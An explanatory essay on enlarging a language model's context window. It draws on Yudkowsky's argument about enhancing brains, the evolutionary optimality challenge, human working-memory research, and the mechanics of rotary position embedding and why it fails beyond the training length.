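# Enlarging a Machine's Working Memory, and the Problem of Modifying a Mind That Is Not Understood

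## What working memory is in a machine, and what enlarging it means

Working memory is the information that a person or machine holds ready for use while thinking, as opposed to what it has learned permanently. Its size is more or less fixed in a person, but in a language model, a program that reads text and continues it, the size is a number that the people running the model can often raise.

Suppose a company has trained a model on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. By the rule of thumb in Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so 8,000 tokens are about the length of a long magazine article. An engineer then changes a setting, and the same model accepts a million tokens, which is longer than *War and Peace*. The model might reason better because it can take more into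 account, or it might reason worse or behave strangely because parts of it that training adjusted to 8,000 tokens work badly at a million. The result depends on what the engineer changed and which parts of the model relied on the old limit.

### Working memory in people

Psychologists estimated the capacity of human working memory long before language models existed. In 1956 George Miller observed in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* that adults who hear a list of digits, letters or words once can repeat about seven of them in order. He measured capacity in chunks, which are groups a person already knows as one thing. Someone who hears F, B, I, C, I, A can store six separate letters or two chunks, FBI and CIA. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that seven was too high because people silently rehearse and regroup the items as they listen. When experiments prevented both, people remembered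 about four chunks.

These figures measure how much information can be held. Since Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed their model of working memory in 1974, psychologists have used the term for manipulating information as well. A person repeating 7, 2, 9, 4 only has to hold the digits. Saying them in order of size also requires rearranging them, and most people manage fewer digits that way. Holding more information therefore doesn't necessarily bring more ability to manipulate it, and the number that engineers raise in a machine nearly always measures how much it can hold.

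### The nearest counterparts in machines

Most leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, calls the window a "working memory" and lists what takes up room in it: the standing instructions, every earlier message, documents and images, the descriptions of any tools, and the answer the model is writing. Any reasoning the model writes out before its answer also takes up room.

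A model's context window is more like papers spread on a desk than like things held in mind. The window holds the text word for word, but each step of the computation has to pass through a list of numbers whose length stays the same when the window grows. Comparing a million tokens with the four chunks of human working memory therefore makes the window look superhuman in a misleading way.

Another family of networks keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the network updates at every token by keeping some of the old content and mixing in some of the new. The network has no window to overrun, so it can read text of any length, but everything it remembers has to fit in the state.

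The third kind of memory is notes kept outside the model. A model can write to a file and read it later, or a search program can fetch passages from a database and insert them into the model's input. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes, though its window holds at most one million tokens at a time. A note has no effect until its text re-enters the window, so the file is closer to long-term storage than to working memory.

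Capacity parameters are numbers that set how much a system can hold or process. They include window length, the size of a recurrent state, a network's width (how many numbers each layer works with), and its depth (how many layers it has).

### Weights, activations and attention

A running network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which determine how the network behaves. The network computes activations as it processes an input and discards them afterwards. A longer context window lets the network hold more activations at once without changing the weights.

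That this is possible at all follows from the way attention works. Attention is the operation by which a transformer determines how much each earlier token counts for the current one. For the current token the network computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*. For every token *i* so far, the current one included, it computes a key, *kᵢ*, and a value, *vᵢ*. It obtains all three by multiplying activations by weights. The match between query and key gives each token a score, where *d* is the length of the lists:

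sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

The network then takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into shares:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its share: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Suppose a network is processing "slept" in "The cat slept", and the scores for the three tokens are 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives shares of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the tokens' values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 40, the output would be about 24, and most of it would come from "cat". A real model does the same with long lists of numbers, many times in each layer.

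The number of tokens, *n*, appears in the formula only as the number of terms in a sum. The same weights therefore work for three tokens or a million, so an engineer can lengthen the window by changing a setting. But the attention shares always sum to one, so each added token takes its share from the others, and attention can be spread more thinly as the window fills. The formula also ignores token order, so designers have to supply each token's position separately, and a model trained on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens has had no training on position 8,001.

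A longer context also requires more memory and computation. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer for keys and values keeps about 524 million numbers at 8,000 tokens and about 65 billion at a million. The number of attention scores grows faster, because each token is compared with all those before it. Each attention operation computes 32 million scores at 8,000 tokens and 500 billion at a million, so 125 times as much text requires more than 15,000 times as many comparisons.

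### Long windows and usable memory

At the start of December 2026, the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November, has the same limits according to a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). In October, 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* that input, reasoning and answer share a single window of 1,048,576 tokens in Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Levytam (2026) gave a million for the Neon version in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*. On 2 December, a smaller company, Subquadratic, announced a window of four million tokens in *Introducing SubQ Savant,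 an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

These are limits on what a service accepts, and they are partly commercial choices. For the same subscriber, Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 500,000 tokens in chat and a million in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A published window also doesn't show the training length, which is the number of tokens in the sequences the company used to train the model.

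A model can't necessarily make good use of everything that fits in its window. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot, and advises them to choose carefully what they put in. Google Cloud's *Long context* credits Gemini with "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)". The two statements are compatible, because retrieval tests whether a model can find a passage held in its window. A model can pass that test and still fail to combine forty passages into one correct conclusion.

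In Subquadratic's figures, Savant also scores higher on finding items in long texts than on reasoning about such texts. It scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, whose artificial tasks largely involve finding and tracing planted items, and 68% on LongBench V2, a multiple-choice test of reasoning over long documents. The two tests use different texts, lengths and scoring, so the gap of about 25 points does not measure how much is lost between holding information and manipulating it. Savant also uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selection of the earlier ones. This keeps the computation per token constant at any length, but a sentence can be inside the context window and have no effect on the answer.

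Enlarging a memory is also different from filling it. If an engineer raises the limit and changes nothing else, the same short question produces exactly the same calculation as before, and any harm can arise only once someone uses the added space. But some ways of lengthening a window change how the network represents position, which affects short texts too. Some models are also told their own capacity. With each request to Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's service inserts a line stating that the model has a million tokens to work with, while the line for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 200,000. Changing the window of such a model therefore also slightly changes the text it reads.

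### Four operations that share a name

People speak of "enlarging" a model's memory for at least four operations, and the worry about misfiring parts applies to them very unequally.

A company can train a new model with a longer window from the start. No part of this model has adapted to a shorter window, so none can fail because the window was enlarged. The model may still differ from one trained with a shorter window, since the amount of input a network can process at once during training may influence what it learns.

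More commonly, engineers use context extension, which means lengthening the window of a model that already works, usually with some further training on long texts. This training lets the existing parts of the model readjust, though perhaps only in the respects that it exercises. Training on long documents might teach a model to find facts far back in a text without teaching it how to behave in a very long conversation, where its behavior might stay the same or change in ways nobody intended.

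A model can also run past its training length without further training. The engineer with the 8,000-token model does this if only the setting changes, and the worry is strongest here because every part of the model meets conditions that training never prepared it for. Customers of commercial services can seldom do this. Anthropic's service, for example, rejects an input that exceeds the window and cuts off an answer that reaches the limit. Anyone who holds the weights can do it, and with a recurrent network they only need to keep feeding it text, without changing a setting.

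Finally, a developer can add stored memories without changing the network. Claude's chat service already does something like this when a conversation nears the limit. It replaces earlier messages with a summary so the conversation can continue, and keeps the full history available to the model. The network then only handles lengths that fit its window, but problems can still come from a poor summary, a badly chosen passage, or a build-up of old material that shifts the model's behaviour.

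### Three kinds of outcome

A model with a larger memory can become less accurate while remaining the same sort of system. For example, it might overlook a clause on page 400 when reading a 900-page contract. Context rot is one such loss of accuracy.

The model's character can change, meaning its tone, the values it expresses, or how readily it complies or refuses. Its sentences stay fluent, and its facts may stay correct. A polite assistant that becomes flattering or hostile after several hundred messages counts as a change in character, regardless of its test scores.

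A model can also break down, repeating one phrase endlessly, stringing tokens together without grammar, or producing activations that grow until the arithmetic fails. Breakdown differs from inaccuracy in that the model loses coherence. If a model's accuracy on questions falls from 90% to 40% but its answers are still clear and relevant, it has become very inaccurate but has not broken down.

In the worry about misfiring parts, destabilising a system means causing a breakdown, a loss of coherence or a change of character, not a small loss of accuracy. The distinction matters in practice because evidence for one outcome is poor evidence for another. Nearly all published tests of long windows consist of questions with known answers. These tests reveal lost accuracy well and would expose most breakdowns, but a model could get full marks on them even if its character had changed beyond recognition.

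### Understanding by behaviour and by mechanism

Whether anyone can foresee these outcomes depends on what they understand about the system. They can understand it by its behaviour, which means they can predict what it will do from a record of what it has done, or by its mechanism, which means they know which internal processes produce the behaviour.

A program can produce correct output for decades despite a flaw that is visible in its code. Many business programs of the 1960s and later stored the year as two digits. Their dates were correct for years, so people who judged them by their output had no reason to expect trouble, but anyone who had read the code could predict that they would fail on 1 January 2000.

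An engineer who finds that a model is 97% accurate at 10,000 tokens, 96% at 20,000 and 94% at 40,000 can forecast about 90% at 80,000. This is understanding the model by its behaviour, and such forecasts are often good. But they assume that nothing inside the model depends on a threshold between 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, which the three measurements cannot confirm.

Engineers have every weight of a neural network and its attention formula, so in that sense they know exactly what it computes. But the billions of weights are unlabelled, and the formula is the same whether they serve to match a pronoun to a name or to keep a tone of voice, so reading them does not show how the network produces its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal computations produce that behaviour. Its results are piecemeal. Researchers may know in detail how a model copies a name from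 earlier in a text and almost nothing about how it stays polite. A longer context window, once it fills, affects every attention calculation in the network, including those nobody has explained.

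## The argument from the human brain: parts tuned to one another

The worry that a larger memory could upset the rest of the mind predates today's language models and was first about people. In January 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the essay *Growing Up is Hard*. He addressed it to his fellow transhumanists, people who want to use technology to raise human abilities beyond their natural limits. He thought many of them took the difficulty too lightly. The frontal cortex, the front of the brain's folded outer layer, grew relative to the rest of the brain as apes evolved into humans. Yudkowsky thought that enlarging it further was more likely to produce someone mentally ill than something better than a human.

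### Four premises

He didn't number his premises, but there are four of them, and they stand or fall separately.

First, each part of a brain suits the other parts as they are now. Natural selection tested frontal cortices only in combination with a particular parietal cortex, a particular supply of dopamine and so on, and the ones that worked in that combination survived. The rest of the brain is an environment for each part, just as the savannah was for the whole animal. Enlarging one part therefore changes the conditions for all the others, even if they are not directly altered.

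Yudkowsky's second premise is that testing produces robustness only over the range of conditions tested, so a brain shaped by many generations of evolution may still fail outside that range. A solution that evolved for three problems sometimes covers a fourth, but often doesn't. His evidence was psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Drugs, brain tumours and lack of sleep can all cause it, and one leading hypothesis blamed an excess of dopamine so slight that years of brain scans had not clearly identified it. He reasoned that if such a small change can do so much harm, the safe range must be narrow.

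According to the third premise, a brain that has survived one modification is already outside the range in which its parts evolved, and it may have used up whatever tolerance for change it had. If the first change had a 90% chance of working and the next four were equally safe, all five would succeed 59% of the time. If the chance instead fell by ten percentage points at each step, to 50% for the fifth, all five would succeed only 15% of the time. On this view, success with one enlargement is poor evidence that the next will succeed.

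Lastly, some failures come late or escape notice. A form of madness might take years to show. A person's goals might shift gradually, and the person would have to judge the shift with the same brain that had changed. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people's values drift all their lives and that they are usually content with the result. Others replied that contentment afterwards proves little, since a man who deleted his own intelligence wouldn't regret it either.

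Yudkowsky did not call enhancement impossible. He imagined a superior intelligence that understood the brain well enough to change one thing while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. He also thought that a modular, cleanly designed AI could upgrade itself a billion times in succession with guarantees of correctness. A reader doubted this, because proving that a new component works correctly doesn't show that it will improve the whole system in an unpredictable world. Yudkowsky's argument was about brains, and he used AI as a contrast. Today's language models match neither case, since nobody designed their internal parts and those parts did not evolve. Applying his argument to a trained network is therefore a further step, which the essay does not take.

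### Williams syndrome

Yudkowsky's example of a real brain with altered proportions is Williams syndrome, which he took from *The Symbolic Species* (1997) by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. People with the syndrome lack a small stretch of chromosome 7. As children they are extremely sociable and don't show the usual fear of strange adults. They often speak early, in complex sentences and with a large vocabulary, yet some never learn basic arithmetic, and they fail at simple problems involving shapes. Post-mortem examinations and scans have found that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual, while the frontal lobes and the cerebellum are of normal size.

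A small posterior cortex explains the trouble with shapes, which the brain processes there, but not the talkativeness. Deacon proposed that the frontal lobes, though no larger than anyone else's, are too large relative to the rest of the brain, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, prevail more often than they should. Yudkowsky added that a child whose brain keeps directing attention to speech and people will get a lot of practice with both.

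If that is right, a change of proportion can alter a person's character and leave them coherent. But one of his readers suggested that practice alone might account for the verbal skill, as it does for the dexterous feet of people born without arms, though he conceded that practice could hardly remove a child's fear of strangers. Another reported that linguistic analysis shows the skill to be less than it appears. People with the syndrome make errors of grammar and word formation, and when learning a new language, they pick up words quickly but fit them into the sentence patterns of their own. The deletion behind the syndrome removes more than twenty genes, any of which may affect the brain directly, so the sociability could come from a missing gene and have little to do with relative size. The syndrome is good evidence that a brain can differ markedly in character without breaking down, but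 it does little to show that proportion is the reason.

### Robustness, and growth in proportion

Readers also disputed the premise that tolerances are narrow. One quoted a 2007 review by the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who counts robustness among the fundamental characteristics of biological systems. Organisms generally keep working when the concentration of one compound is somewhat off. Others mentioned kidney transplants, which succeed because organs are fairly self-contained, and patients whose brains reorganise after an injury.

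A donated kidney does the old kidney's work at about the old size, and an injured brain recovers part of what it had, so neither is a case of enlargement. But both show robustness, and as the reader who quoted Kitano observed, a system that resists accidental disturbance will also resist a deliberate one. An attempted enhancement might therefore have no effect, rather than cause madness.

Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, replied that if the danger lies in upsetting the brain's proportions, one can preserve them. He wrote that speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor should obviously work, and that adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion would probably work too. After that, one could search for better relative sizes. Evolution had only slow components and a limited number of them, so its failure to build such brains didn't show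 that they wouldn't work.

Another reader noticed a problem with the first suggestion. Brains learn which events belong together partly from how much time passes between them, and the world would not speed up along with the brain. To a mind running ten times faster, a half-second gap would seem like five seconds.

If a brain region doubles in size, it cannot keep both the number of signals each neuron receives and the fraction of the region they come from. Suppose a region has 1,000 neurons, each of which receives signals from 100 others, or a tenth of the region. If the region doubles and every neuron still receives 100 signals, they come from only a twentieth of the region. If they still come from a tenth, each neuron receives 200 signals, and one that used to fire when 50 arrived together will fire far too easily. Somebody therefore has to decide which proportions matter and retune the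 rest. Hanson may well be right that uniform growth is safer than lopsided growth, but enlarging working memory alone is lopsided growth, so his reply does not defend it.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Yudkowsky's argument gives reason to be suspicious of nearly every change to a brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose thinking on the subject Yudkowsky mentioned with approval, had meanwhile looked for a way to tell the promising changes from the dangerous ones. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) define an enhancement as anything that improves some part of the human organism beyond its normal healthy state or gives it a new capacity. An enhancement in this sense needn't be good for anyone, so sweat glands that produce more sweat would qualify. To judge whether a proposed enhancement is likely to bring a net benefit, they ask "why have we not already evolved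 to be that way?"

They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and it has three kinds of good answer. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) revised these categories and gave them their current names.

Altered tradeoffs are cases where circumstances have changed since the human body evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A brain that used more energy would have been a serious liability for hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, but it would be a trivial one for somebody with a full refrigerator. Caesarean sections have similarly relaxed the limit that the birth canal set on the size of a baby's head.

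Evolutionary incapacity covers traits that would have helped our ancestors but that natural selection could not produce. Diamond teeth are one example, because no organism can make diamond. Other improvements are blocked because the intermediate stages would reduce fitness. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily than a normal one, so selection cannot remove it gradually. Still other improvements have not had enough time to spread. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

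Value discordance means that people want something different from what natural selection rewards. Contraception, for example, lowers reproductive fitness, but the people who use it are glad to have it.

A proposal that fits one of these answers gets what Bostrom and colleagues call a green light. It may still fail for ordinary medical reasons, but the general suspicion of tampering with nature no longer counts against it. If no answer fits, one should expect a hidden drawback. Their example is a pill that improves long-term memory. If nobody can think why a better memory would have harmed our ancestors, the pill may do harm that nobody has thought of, such as an illness that appears after a long delay or a slight deterioration that is hard to trace to the pill. Scientists engineered a strain of laboratory mice, known as "Doogie", to have better memory, and the mice turned out to be more sensitive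 to pain as well.

The bioethicists Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge assumes evolution works better than it does. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the three categories are themselves a list of ways in which evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution will only lead to too many false alarms. That is a fair defence for someone worried about harm, but false alarms also matter if they keep a useful treatment from being used.

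They also make clear that someone with a complete and accurate account of the mechanisms involved would not need the challenge, because that person could work out the side effects directly instead of relying on a rule of thumb about evolution. The challenge is a tool for people who have to decide without such an account.

### Why people hold only about four chunks

Imagine a treatment that raises a healthy adult's working memory from four chunks to eight. Why don't people hold eight already?

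One possible explanation is that the limit saves energy. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* treats the limit as a balance between better performance and the neural activity it requires. A toy model, much simpler than the theory, shows how the balance can shift. Let *r* be the amount of neural activity a person spends on remembering, let the losses from errors be 1/r, and let the burden of using energy be c·r, where c is higher when energy is scarcer. The total, 1/r + c·r, is smallest when r = 1/√c. If energy becomes four times easier to get, c falls to a quarter of its value and the best *r* doubles. On this account, the brain still economises as though food were scarce, but the tradeoff has changed, so the treatment can go ahead.

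The answer is less comfortable for attention, because the tradeoff may have changed for desk work but has changed less for activities that require awareness of one's surroundings, such as crossing a busy road. In a classic laboratory task, people follow one voice while trying to ignore another, which at some point speaks their name. Those with a large working memory often fail to hear it. Such concentration could have killed an ancestor absorbed in making a tool, but it may help a modern accountant. Bostrom and colleagues make much the same point about peripheral awareness, which mattered when there were predators to watch for and is mostly a distraction when working on a spreadsheet.

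Selection probably could have produced such a modest increase. People already differ in how much they can hold in working memory, which gave selection variation to act on, and *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System* reports a proposal that enhanced working memory was a key factor in human cognitive evolution. If so, selection has raised the limit before and may just be slow in raising it again. A capacity of 400 chunks could easily be beyond what selection can produce, but that wouldn't show whether the rest of the brain could use that many.

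A larger working memory could also have left people with fewer offspring while being well worth having, which would be a case of value discordance. There is little direct evidence on this. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, a review of research on other animals, expects both positive and negative relationships between cognitive performance and fitness. Neural tissue takes up space and energy, cognitive abilities can conflict with one another, and in some circumstances remembering more brings no benefit.

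The challenge thus yields several plausible explanations with different implications. If energy sets the limit, eight chunks are probably safe. If people hold four because eight would interfere with one another, or because a small memory helps a learner, the treatment could make them think worse. Bostrom and colleagues regard this kind of split as ordinary scientific uncertainty, to be handled by weighing the odds or learning more. Here, learning more would mean finding the mechanism behind the limit.

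### Evidence from drugs, prodigies and chimpanzees

Nobody has doubled an adult's working memory, so all the evidence is indirect. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig collected some of it in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), a short review of drugs taken to improve thinking. They argued that more of a mental ability is not always better, and gave two reasons.

An ability can overshoot within a single task. Hills and Hertwig use sustained attention as their example. Let F(t) be what a person gains by staying with one goal for *t* seconds, and let T be the time it takes to switch to another. The gain per second is then

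F(t) / (t + T)

In their illustration, F(t) is 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T is 5 seconds. Leaving after one second gives a rate of 0.075. The rate peaks at 0.104 after about three seconds, then falls to 0.067 at ten seconds and 0.040 at twenty. A drug that lengthens concentration would raise the rate for a person who leaves after one second and lower it for a person who already stays for three.

Drug trials show something like this pattern. In one study, modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped low performers on a word-association puzzle and made high performers worse. *Pills or Push-Ups?* describes the same rise and fall with increasing dose for methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine. Some of this may be an artefact, because good performers have little room to improve on an easy test, and people selected for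 high scores tend to do worse next time with or without a drug. But the curve appears with several drugs, and both too much and too little of a neurotransmitter can impair thinking, so it is probably real.

The other failure is that a different ability gets worse. Suppose two abilities share ten units of some resource, and performance at each is the square root of its share. With an even split, each performs at 2.24. Moving two units from one to the other raises the second to 2.65 and lowers the first to 1.73, a gain of 0.41 and a loss of 0.50. Hills and Hertwig argue that the loss must exceed the gain wherever evolution has settled on the best split, since otherwise the split would have kept changing.

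*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* goes further, arguing that any improvement in one function must bring a loss in another, because neurons compete to represent and process information and the brain's capacity is limited. This claim is too strong. It holds if the total capacity is fixed and fully in use, which is a reasonable assumption for a drug that redistributes attention, but enlarging a memory is supposed to raise the total. With twelve units to share, both abilities in the example could improve. More specific tradeoffs are more plausible. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* cites evidence suggesting one between working memory and long-term memory, and another between the stability of working memory and its flexibility. A mind that holds its contents firmly will be slow to replace them when the task changes.

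People with extraordinary memories provide the most vivid evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky and could find no distinct limits to his memory. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at faces. Other people pick out a few lasting features and ignore the rest, but he retained every shift of expression, so the same face looked different each time. Hills and Hertwig cite him as a possible case of a memory that hampers abstraction because it can't separate the important from the trivial. But he was one man, his gift was mostly for long-term memory, and nobody knows what he would have been like without it.

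Some apparent enlargements of memory leave its limit unchanged, so they do not test any of the argument's premises. In an American experiment around 1980, a student practiced for 20 months until he could repeat 79 digits, more than ten times the usual number, but he could repeat only about six letters. He had learned to group digits into chunks by relating them to numbers he already knew. Each chunk held more digits, but the number of chunks he could hold had not changed.

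The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa, of Kyoto University, has proposed a tradeoff between memory and language in human evolution. He trained chimpanzees to recall, in order, the positions of numerals that flashed on a screen. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu did this faster and more accurately than human adults, even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds. Matsuzawa suggested that our common ancestor had the same skill and that humans lost it as they acquired language, because brain volume was limited and gaining a new ability meant losing an old one.

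His critics have attacked both the reasoning and the result. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so it isn't obvious that humans had to lose one ability to gain another, and two species that lived in different environments could differ without such a trade. Ayumu had also practised for years. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson gave two undergraduates 6,000 practice trials at a slower speed and then tested them on five numerals at 210 milliseconds. The students scored 94% and 96%, better than any chimpanzee on record. With more numerals the apes may still be ahead. In a later study by Sean Roberts and Justin Quillinan, the best human reached 80% accuracy with six numerals, while chimpanzees had reportedly reached it with eight. But none of the humans in that study had practised nearly as much as Cook and Wilson's. The hypothesis remains possible, but it is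 too uncertain to support a general rule that better memory means weaker thought.

### Attempts to train working memory

Many experimenters have tried to enlarge working memory through training, which ought to be the most direct test available. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, combined studies of healthy adults who had done computerised mental training. They counted a task as a test of working memory only if people had to process information as well as store it, and they set aside tasks that closely resembled the training.

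Across 52 comparisons with 3,737 participants, training improved working memory by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Performance on tasks similar to the trained ones improved by 1.15 standard deviations, enough to move that person to the 87th. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not find larger gains in intelligence.

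Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), reached a similar result by pooling meta-analyses that covered children and older people as well. Working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations, and on less closely related abilities such as reasoning and language by 0.12. When they kept only the studies whose control group had done something equally demanding, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, these gains fell to 0.19 and 0.01.

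People who start out with a large working memory do better on many tests of thinking, so the missing effect on intelligence needs explaining. Rodas and colleagues suggest that the gain in memory was too small to noticeably affect anything else. Sala and colleagues suggest that capacity may not have increased at all, since participants may just have become better at a certain kind of task. Either way, these experiments cannot settle whether a much larger working memory would be dangerous, because no participant acquired one.

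The human evidence mostly shows lost accuracy: a missed name, a worse score on a puzzle, a face that looks unfamiliar. It makes hidden drawbacks believable. Yudkowsky also predicted altered characters and madness, but his only basis for those predictions was Williams syndrome and the general fragility of the brain.

### The premises applied to a trained network

A trained network is much like a brain in that its parts are tuned to one another. Training begins with random weights, measures the error in the network's predictions, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, given the current values of all the others. After many such steps, each part suits the rest as they are. As a simplified example, one part of a language model might keep a running total of the names in a text, which never passed 50 in training. Another part might treat any total above 40 as a sign that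 the text is a list and not a story. If someone then gave the model an ordinary novel, ten times as long and with 200 names, the model would begin to continue it as a list. A part can therefore misfire while working exactly as training left it, so Yudkowsky's first premise carries over to trained networks.

The evolutionary challenge applies less well to language models. Natural selection acted on the size of human working memory together with the parts that use it, so the size itself may be a clue to what the brain can tolerate. Training a language model adjusts only the weights, while engineers choose the size of the context window. They often keep it short because the cost rises steeply with length, so cheaper computing power would clearly alter the tradeoff. The old limit is therefore no sign of a hidden danger in a larger window, though the parts that developed under that limit may still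 cause trouble.

A network is also reliably robust only over the range that its training covered, but that range is wider than the phrase "tuned to 8,000 tokens" suggests. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a single training text of 8,000 tokens gives it practice with every length up to that limit. Its parts suit all those lengths, but they may or may not work well together on longer texts. Engineers can learn a good deal about this by running the model on longer texts and measuring the errors, an experiment that is harder to perform on a person with an enlarged cortex.

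The greatest difference is that engineers can train the network again. Brains rewire themselves with experience, and one of Yudkowsky's readers proposed enlarging them in small steps, a few years apart, so that they could adapt to each. But generations of selection fitted the brain's parts together, and a patient cannot repeat that process with a larger cortex. Engineers can resume the process that made the network by giving it texts of the new length, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights as before. If the texts include long novels, continuing them as lists will produce large errors, and training will raise the threshold of 40 names until the fault disappears.

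Retraining weakens the third premise most. The chances Yudkowsky gives fall with each step because every modification starts from a brain already outside its range. If retraining makes the network's parts fit together again, the next enlargement starts from a sound base, and five changes in a row need not be riskier than five separate ones. Something comparable must have happened in human evolution, since brains grew to three times the size of a chimpanzee's while selection acted on them throughout. On this reading, the argument counts against enlarging a mind without readjusting it, and much less against enlargement itself.

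But training corrects only those faults that increase the error on the texts it uses. Suppose the same model has another part that counts the exchanges in a conversation and shifts to a more familiar tone after 40 of them. Retraining on novels would not correct that part. The model would handle long novels well but become oddly intimate in long conversations, and a test on novels would not reveal the problem. Retraining also alters weights that were working well, so it may have side effects of its own.

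Late failures arise differently in a network, because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A fault can't develop in them over time, as an illness can in a brain, but an existing fault can have no effect until a particular input triggers it. A model might work well for a year in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, then fail in its first conversation of 700,000. An engineer who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore them if somebody notices the change in behavior.

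## Extending a context window: positions the model has never seen

The attention formula ignores the order of tokens, so most current models encode that order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. RoPE is the clearest known case of a component that works up to a network's original context limit and fails just past it. Engineers understand the failure well enough to calculate where it begins.

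### Position as rotation

Each layer of a transformer runs many attention operations side by side, which engineers call heads. In a single head, a query or a key is a list of *d* numbers, often 128. RoPE splits such a list into 64 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. Counting from zero, pair *j* turns at every token by

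θⱼ = b^(−2j/d)

radians, where a radian is about 57 degrees and *b*, the base, is a constant that was originally 10,000. The first pair turns by a whole radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens. Each later pair turns a little more slowly than the one before it.

If the query stands at position 1,000 and the key at 990, RoPE has turned both arrows of a pair, and only the ten tokens between them affect the angle at which they meet. For a distance of *m* tokens the score, before the division by √d, is

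s(m) = Σⱼ |qⱼ| |kⱼ| cos(mθⱼ + φⱼ)

Here |qⱼ| and |kⱼ| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φⱼ is the angle between them before RoPE turns them. So the score is a sum of 64 waves. The content of the two tokens sets the height and starting point of each wave, and RoPE sets how fast it rises and falls with distance.

A pair's period, the number of tokens it needs for a full turn, is 2π/θⱼ. With *d* = 128 and *b* = 10,000, the slowest pair turns by 10,000^(−126/128), or about 0.000115 radians per token, so its period is about 54,400 tokens. In a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, this pair has turned through only about 27 degrees, while a text of 32,768 tokens would turn it through about 217 degrees.

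By the same arithmetic, 46 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn within 4,096 tokens, so training has covered every angle they can reach. The other 18 reach new angles as soon as the text gets longer. *CoPE* (2026) makes the same division, with only the fast pairs remaining well behaved on longer texts.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured two widely used open models and found that the fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens while the slow ones separate regions of a document. A pair that barely turns is useful for recognising content at any distance. If two matching tokens gain 10 points from the slowest pair when they are adjacent, they still gain 8.9 at a distance of 4,096 tokens. But at 32,768, the match lowers their score by 8 points.

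### Why the failure is abrupt

A model can fail abruptly past its training length, losing the use of nearby passages as well as distant ones. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that LLaMA, an open model from Meta with a training length of 2,048 tokens, could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900.

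They also measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On books, the smallest LLaMA's perplexity rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096, which is about as bad as an untrained network.

Training constrains only the sum of the waves, and only over the distances that occur in training, so large waves can cancel one another inside that range and stop cancelling outside it. This can do far more damage than one slow pair with the wrong sign. Suppose the slowest pair contributes 100 × cos(mθ₆₃) to a score and the next slowest contributes −100 × cos(mθ₆₂). Up to 4,096 tokens, together they never add more than 4. At 8,192 tokens they add about 12.5, and at 16,384 about 26. Since the network takes the exponential of each score, an extra 12.5 multiplies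 a token's weight by more than 250,000. The shares sum to one, so a single distant token with such a score takes attention away from everything else, including the evidence 100 tokens back.

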